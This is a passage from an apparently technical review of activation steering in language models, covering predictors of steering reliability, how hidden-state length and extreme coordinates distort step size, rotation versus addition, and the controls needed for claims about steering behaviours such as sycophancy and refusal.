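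Steering moved about a third of all answers in the wrong direction, with a range of 3% to 50% across behaviours. Two measures predicted which behaviours were more reliable. One was agreement, the average cosine between the difference vector of each pair and the overall steering vector. The other was separability, the gap between the two groups along the steering vector relative to the spread within them:

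d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²) / 2)

Here m₊ and m₋ are the average positions of the two groups along the vector, and s₊ and s₋ are the standard deviations. Behaviours with higher agreement or separability had larger steering effects and fewer answers that moved the wrong way.

Unrelated high-variance directions can lower both measures, although a common offset can't inflate either. For example, in these datasets Braun recorded hidden states at the answer token, which was usually a letter or "Yes" or "No". If the matching answer is A in half the questions and B in the other half, the difference between the letters points one way in half the pairs and the opposite way in the rest. Low agreement could then mean that the hidden states differ more by letter than by behaviour.

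Changing the prompts didn't solve the problem. Braun tried seven formats for the training examples, some with instructions or worked examples. The resulting vectors pointed in clearly different directions but had similar average effects, and mostly worked and failed on the same behaviours.

Separability along a trained classifier's direction also predicted steering, but that result is harder to interpret because Braun measured it on the same 1,000 hidden states used to train the classifier. A classifier with 4,096 weights can separate that few states by chance. So the clean separation Braun found even for hard-to-steer behaviours isn't evidence of a clear encoding.

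A separate study of 50 behaviours found that the separation of vectors did not predict steering success. This is compatible with Braun's result if the study measured separation as the distance between group averages. That distance ignores the spread within the groups, so it can be large even when the groups overlap heavily, whereas Braun's d′ takes the spread into account.

The strength of steering could also explain part of the disagreement. Braun added each vector at its full length, and the behaviours that were easier to steer had larger differences between their paired hidden states. High agreement also lengthens the average of those differences, so the behaviours that scored well on both measures tended to be steered more strongly. Choosing the best strength separately for each behaviour would remove that advantage and could weaken the correlation. But stronger steering alone wouldn't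 explain why fewer answers moved in the wrong direction, so agreement and separability probably do measure something about the direction itself.

Neither measure reliably predicts steering strength across models. Gemma's truthfulness vector had an AUROC of 0.60, which corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.3 if the groups are normally distributed, yet it steered more strongly than Llama's, which separated the groups much better. A vector can have a low d′ because it contains a large irrelevant component that makes detection difficult but has little effect on the model's answers.

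## How vector length changes the strength of steering

The same steering coefficient can have a strong effect in one model and a negligible effect in another, because models normalise each hidden state before using it. Adding a steering vector of length 10 turns a perpendicular hidden state of length 20 by 27°, but one of length 1,000 by only 0.6°. Researchers usually correct for this by scaling the steering vector to a fraction of the hidden state's length. This correction fails when a few extreme coordinates account for most of that length.

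### Measuring a step against the hidden state

Hidden states differ in length between models, layers and tokens. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) needed steps of length 8 to 14 to steer a Llama model and 200 to 1,200 to steer a Gemma model. It attributes the gap mainly to how the two models' sparse autoencoders scale their directions. But its formula first scales every direction to length one, which should remove that difference. Longer hidden states in Gemma are a more likely cause. Within Gemma 2 2B, *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that hidden states get longer with depth and that large steering coefficients did the most harm in early layers.

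The usual remedy is a relative step, where v̂ is the steering direction scaled to length one:

h → h + c‖h‖v̂

Xenos and colleagues tried values of c from 0 to 1, and say that a given c means the same thing at every layer and in every model. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) instead measures the step as a fraction of the average length of the hidden states at a layer. A long hidden state at the first token can inflate that average. If 99 tokens have hidden states of length 30 and the first token's has length 3,000, the average is about 60, so a step of 10% of the average is 20% of the length of a typical token's hidden state.

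A relative step can also be far larger than any natural difference. In the vision-language model that *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steered towards emotions, the average length was 244 to 391 for hidden states and 33 to 59 for the mean differences. A step with c = 1 would have been about seven times as long as the mean difference, so the study rejected hidden-state length as its unit. Herbster and colleagues avoided this problem in their honesty experiment by using the gap between the two groups as the unit.

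### How one extreme coordinate distorts the step

Suppose a hidden state has 999 coordinates of size 1 and one of size 300. Its length is √(999 + 300²) ≈ 302, so a step 10% as long has a length of about 30. The part of the vector made up of the 999 small coordinates has a length of √999 ≈ 31.6. If the step lies within those coordinates and is perpendicular to the hidden state, it turns the whole vector by about 6° but the small-coordinate part by about 44°.

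The table shows how RMSNorm changes this step, ignoring the learned gains and anything else the layers add. The last two rows apply near the end of the network, where Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that late blocks cancel the extreme values.

| Stage | Extreme coordinate | Length of ordinary part | Length of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after steering | 300 | 31.6 | 30.2 |
| After the next normalisation | 31.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
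| After late layers cancel the extreme value | 0 | 31.6 | 30.2 |
| After the normalisation that follows | 0 | 22.9 | 21.8 |

At the next layer, the normalised step has a length of 3.1, the same as in a hidden state with no extreme coordinate, so the relative rule works in that sense. But the ordinary part has a length of only 3.3, about a tenth of the 31 it would have without the extreme coordinate. Once the extreme value is gone, the step makes up 69% of the vector's length, although it began as a 10% change.

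*Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) derives the same shrinkage for a model that generates video. A coordinate of size A multiplies all the others by about 1/√(1 + A²/E), where E is the sum of the squares of those other coordinates. In the example, this factor is 0.105.

The problem is small if extreme coordinates occur only at the first token and a researcher steers only the tokens the model generates. It is larger if the steering covers the whole prompt, or if the model has extreme coordinates at many tokens. The size of these coordinates also varies widely between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but no more than 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Leaving extreme coordinates out when measuring length would reduce the step in the example from 30 to 3.2.

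### Too little and too much

Steering a model harder doesn't always strengthen the intended behaviour. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved that the output stops depending on the prompt as the strength grows without limit. This happens because, when the scaled steering vector αv is much longer than the activation h, normalising h + αv gives nearly the same result as normalising v alone.

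In a simplified model without normalisation, weak steering increases prediction error with the square of its strength, so doubling a small step quadruples the added error. As the strength increases, most tokens related to the concept first become more likely and then less likely, as a few tokens take up most of the probability. Experiments on eleven language models mostly showed the same patterns. The same steering coefficient can therefore be below the strength at which most of the concept's tokens peak in one model and well above it in another.

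### Does steerability grow with model size?

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) show in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* how such differences can produce a false trend. They audited 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, using concepts such as Paris. Each concept's direction was the difference between the model's mean activations on sentences about the concept and on neutral sentences.

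The first experiment added the raw mean difference with the same coefficient at a fixed layer and measured the probability of a target token. Across five Qwen3 models, the effect grew steadily with model size. But the length of the mean difference varied between 12% and 27% of the hidden state's length, with no clear relation to model size, so the same coefficient added a larger vector, relative to the hidden state, in some models than in others.

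The corrected test used relative steps and compared the log-probabilities of words for the concept with those of words for a control, such as Tokyo. The layer and strength were chosen on one set of concepts, then tested on others. A concept passed if steering along its own direction favoured its words over the control's, steering along the control's direction had the opposite effect, and random directions did not produce the original effect. The first row below also uses relative steps, but with a layer and strength fixed by hand.

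| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, fixed layer and strength | 50% | 88% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Pass rate, settings chosen on other concepts | 71% | 100% | 79% | 79% | 75% |
| Average effect, settings chosen on other concepts | 9.4 | 17.2 | 6.9 | 13.2 | 13.1 |

The corrected effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling of model size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73. The trend is not statistically significant, although a moderate increase remains possible.

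Wu and colleagues conclude that correcting any one of the units, the readout or the operating point (the layer and strength) is enough to remove the apparent trend. Their breakdown directly supports this only for the readout, because they used the corrected readout with every combination of units and operating point. With the corrected readout, raw units and a fixed operating point, the slope was 0.22 (interval −0.02 to 0.62), just short of statistical significance.

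The effect also depended on the type of concept. In Qwen3-8B, it averaged 20.4 for objects but only 7.5 for abstract concepts such as freedom and justice. Results for cities and animals may therefore overstate how easily one can steer a value.

### Extreme emotion scores in Gemma-3

In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) steered nine models with up to 3 billion parameters. The main comparison used steps of 2 to 3% of the hidden state's length at every layer, and scored each emotion by how far the hidden state moved along that emotion's direction. Steering towards happiness raised this score by 7,591 in the base Gemma-3-1B and 4,363 in the instruction-tuned version, but by only 16 and 23 in the two versions of Llama-3.2-3B.

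Gemma-3 is also extremely anisotropic, in that its hidden states share a common offset. In the instruction-tuned version, hidden states on unrelated neutral sentences had an average cosine of 0.988. The emotion vectors had a lower average cosine, about 0.60 in the base version.

Jeong argues that Gemma's scores reflect this geometry and not a stronger representation of emotion. The formula for a relative step suggests a more specific cause. At the layer where the step is added, the score changes by:

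v̂·(h + c‖h‖v̂) − v̂·h = c‖h‖

The average cosine doesn't appear in this formula. A longer hidden state gives a larger score, whatever the vector represents. The formula doesn't predict the final scores exactly, because steps at several layers add up and later layers react to them. Jeong tried dividing the scores by one minus the average cosine, but for Gemma-3 that divisor was 0.012, which made its scores even more extreme. Dividing by the hidden state's length would be a more natural correction.

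The generated text doesn't match the ranking by score either. At a strength of 5%, Gemma-3 repeated words such as "contentment", while base Llama-3.2-3B, which had some of the lowest scores, became incoherent, with perplexity 125 times as high as at 0.5%. Gemma-3's perplexity fell because repeated words are easy to predict, so low perplexity alone doesn't show that a steered model still writes well. Steering did change the emotion expressed, since a separate classifier detected the expected shift in 37 of 40 comparisons.

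### Adding a vector or rotating the hidden state

Rotation turns the hidden state towards a direction without changing its length. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) argues for rotation on the grounds that hidden states grow longer across layers, which makes coefficients hard to tune, and that RMSNorm keeps direction but discards length. However, *Selective Steering* (2026) proves that the efficient implementation of Angular Steering doesn't fully preserve length.

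Some work also assumes that hidden states at a given layer have nearly equal lengths. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) models them as points on a sphere, and Guda describes them as lying in a thin shell. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) measures how much the lengths vary in seven models. The table gives the standard deviation of the lengths as a percentage of their mean, measured three quarters of the way through each network.

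| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8% | 140% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 9% | 126% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7% | 479% | 11% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 53% | 100% | 21% |

The thin shell therefore describes the last prompt token in Llama and Qwen fairly well, but not all tokens or Gemma. Vector lengths varied least after the final layer in every model, and Gemma's varied widely at most earlier layers. But rotation doesn't require equal lengths, because it can preserve the length of each token's vector.

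Aparin and Gaintseva also tested whether the length of a hidden state encodes concepts. Probes for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment worked about as well on hidden states scaled to length one as on the originals, while probes given only the length did little better than chance. This supports the idea that concepts are encoded in direction.

They then compared rotation with addition at the same final cosine γ between the hidden state and the steering direction. For a hidden state that starts perpendicular to the steering direction, addition multiplies the length by 1/√(1 − γ²), which is 1.05 when γ is 0.3 and 1.40 when γ is 0.7. Rotation leaves the length unchanged, so it shrinks the component along the original direction to 71% of its size when γ is 0.7.

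At low γ, the two methods performed similarly. At high γ, rotation raised perplexity much more and lowered MMLU scores further. Making the rotated vectors 20% longer at γ = 0.7 reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while scores on the target concept changed by at most about 2.5 points. But restoring the original length after adding a fixed vector made little difference, so preserving length isn't harmful in every case.

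Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer hidden state has more capacity for other information. A simpler possible explanation is that the next block changes the direction of a longer vector less. Both methods produce the same direction, so the block receives the same normalised input and adds the same output in both cases. The experiments steered only one layer in each model, so they don't show whether the advantage holds at other layers.

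Rotation doesn't solve the problem of extreme coordinates either. In the earlier example, a 6° turn of the whole vector still turns the ordinary part by 44°.

### Controls for claims about steering a value

Raj tested several useful controls on sycophancy, refusal, corrigibility and four other behaviours in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Together with the audit, the experiments suggest what a convincing claim needs:

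- **A stated dose.** Researchers should give the step's length, its share of the hidden state's length, and its share after leaving out extreme coordinates. Even this doesn't guarantee an equal effect on different models, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.
- **Settings fixed before the final test.** Raj chose the layer and strength on validation questions and then froze them. The average gain in the probability of the intended answer was 12.5 percentage points on those questions and 12.4 on new ones.
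- **Matched control directions.** Raj used random directions of the same length, directions from examples with shuffled labels, and random directions with the same KL divergence on unrelated prompts. All three had average effects near zero. The KL control is the most informative when extreme coordinates distort length, because it matches the change in the model's output.
- **Tests of other values.** Steering one behaviour can change another, and the cosine between their directions is a poor guide to how much. Across 1,176 measurements, its rank correlation with the change was 0.29, and the correlation between their absolute sizes was only 0.04.
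- **Tests of abilities not used to choose the settings.** Raj allowed a loss of up to three percentage points on each of three benchmarks. On new questions, 40 of 55 settings kept both the behavioural gain and the required accuracy. But average accuracy on GSM8K, a mathematics test that played no part in the selection, fell by 10 points.
- **Open-ended answers.** A steering vector that changes multiple-choice answers may not change what a model writes. On a scale from 0 to 4, steering against and towards sycophancy gave average scores of 1.35 and 2.77, compared with 2.29 without steering. For hallucination, steering in either direction raised the score from 1.86 to about 2.08.
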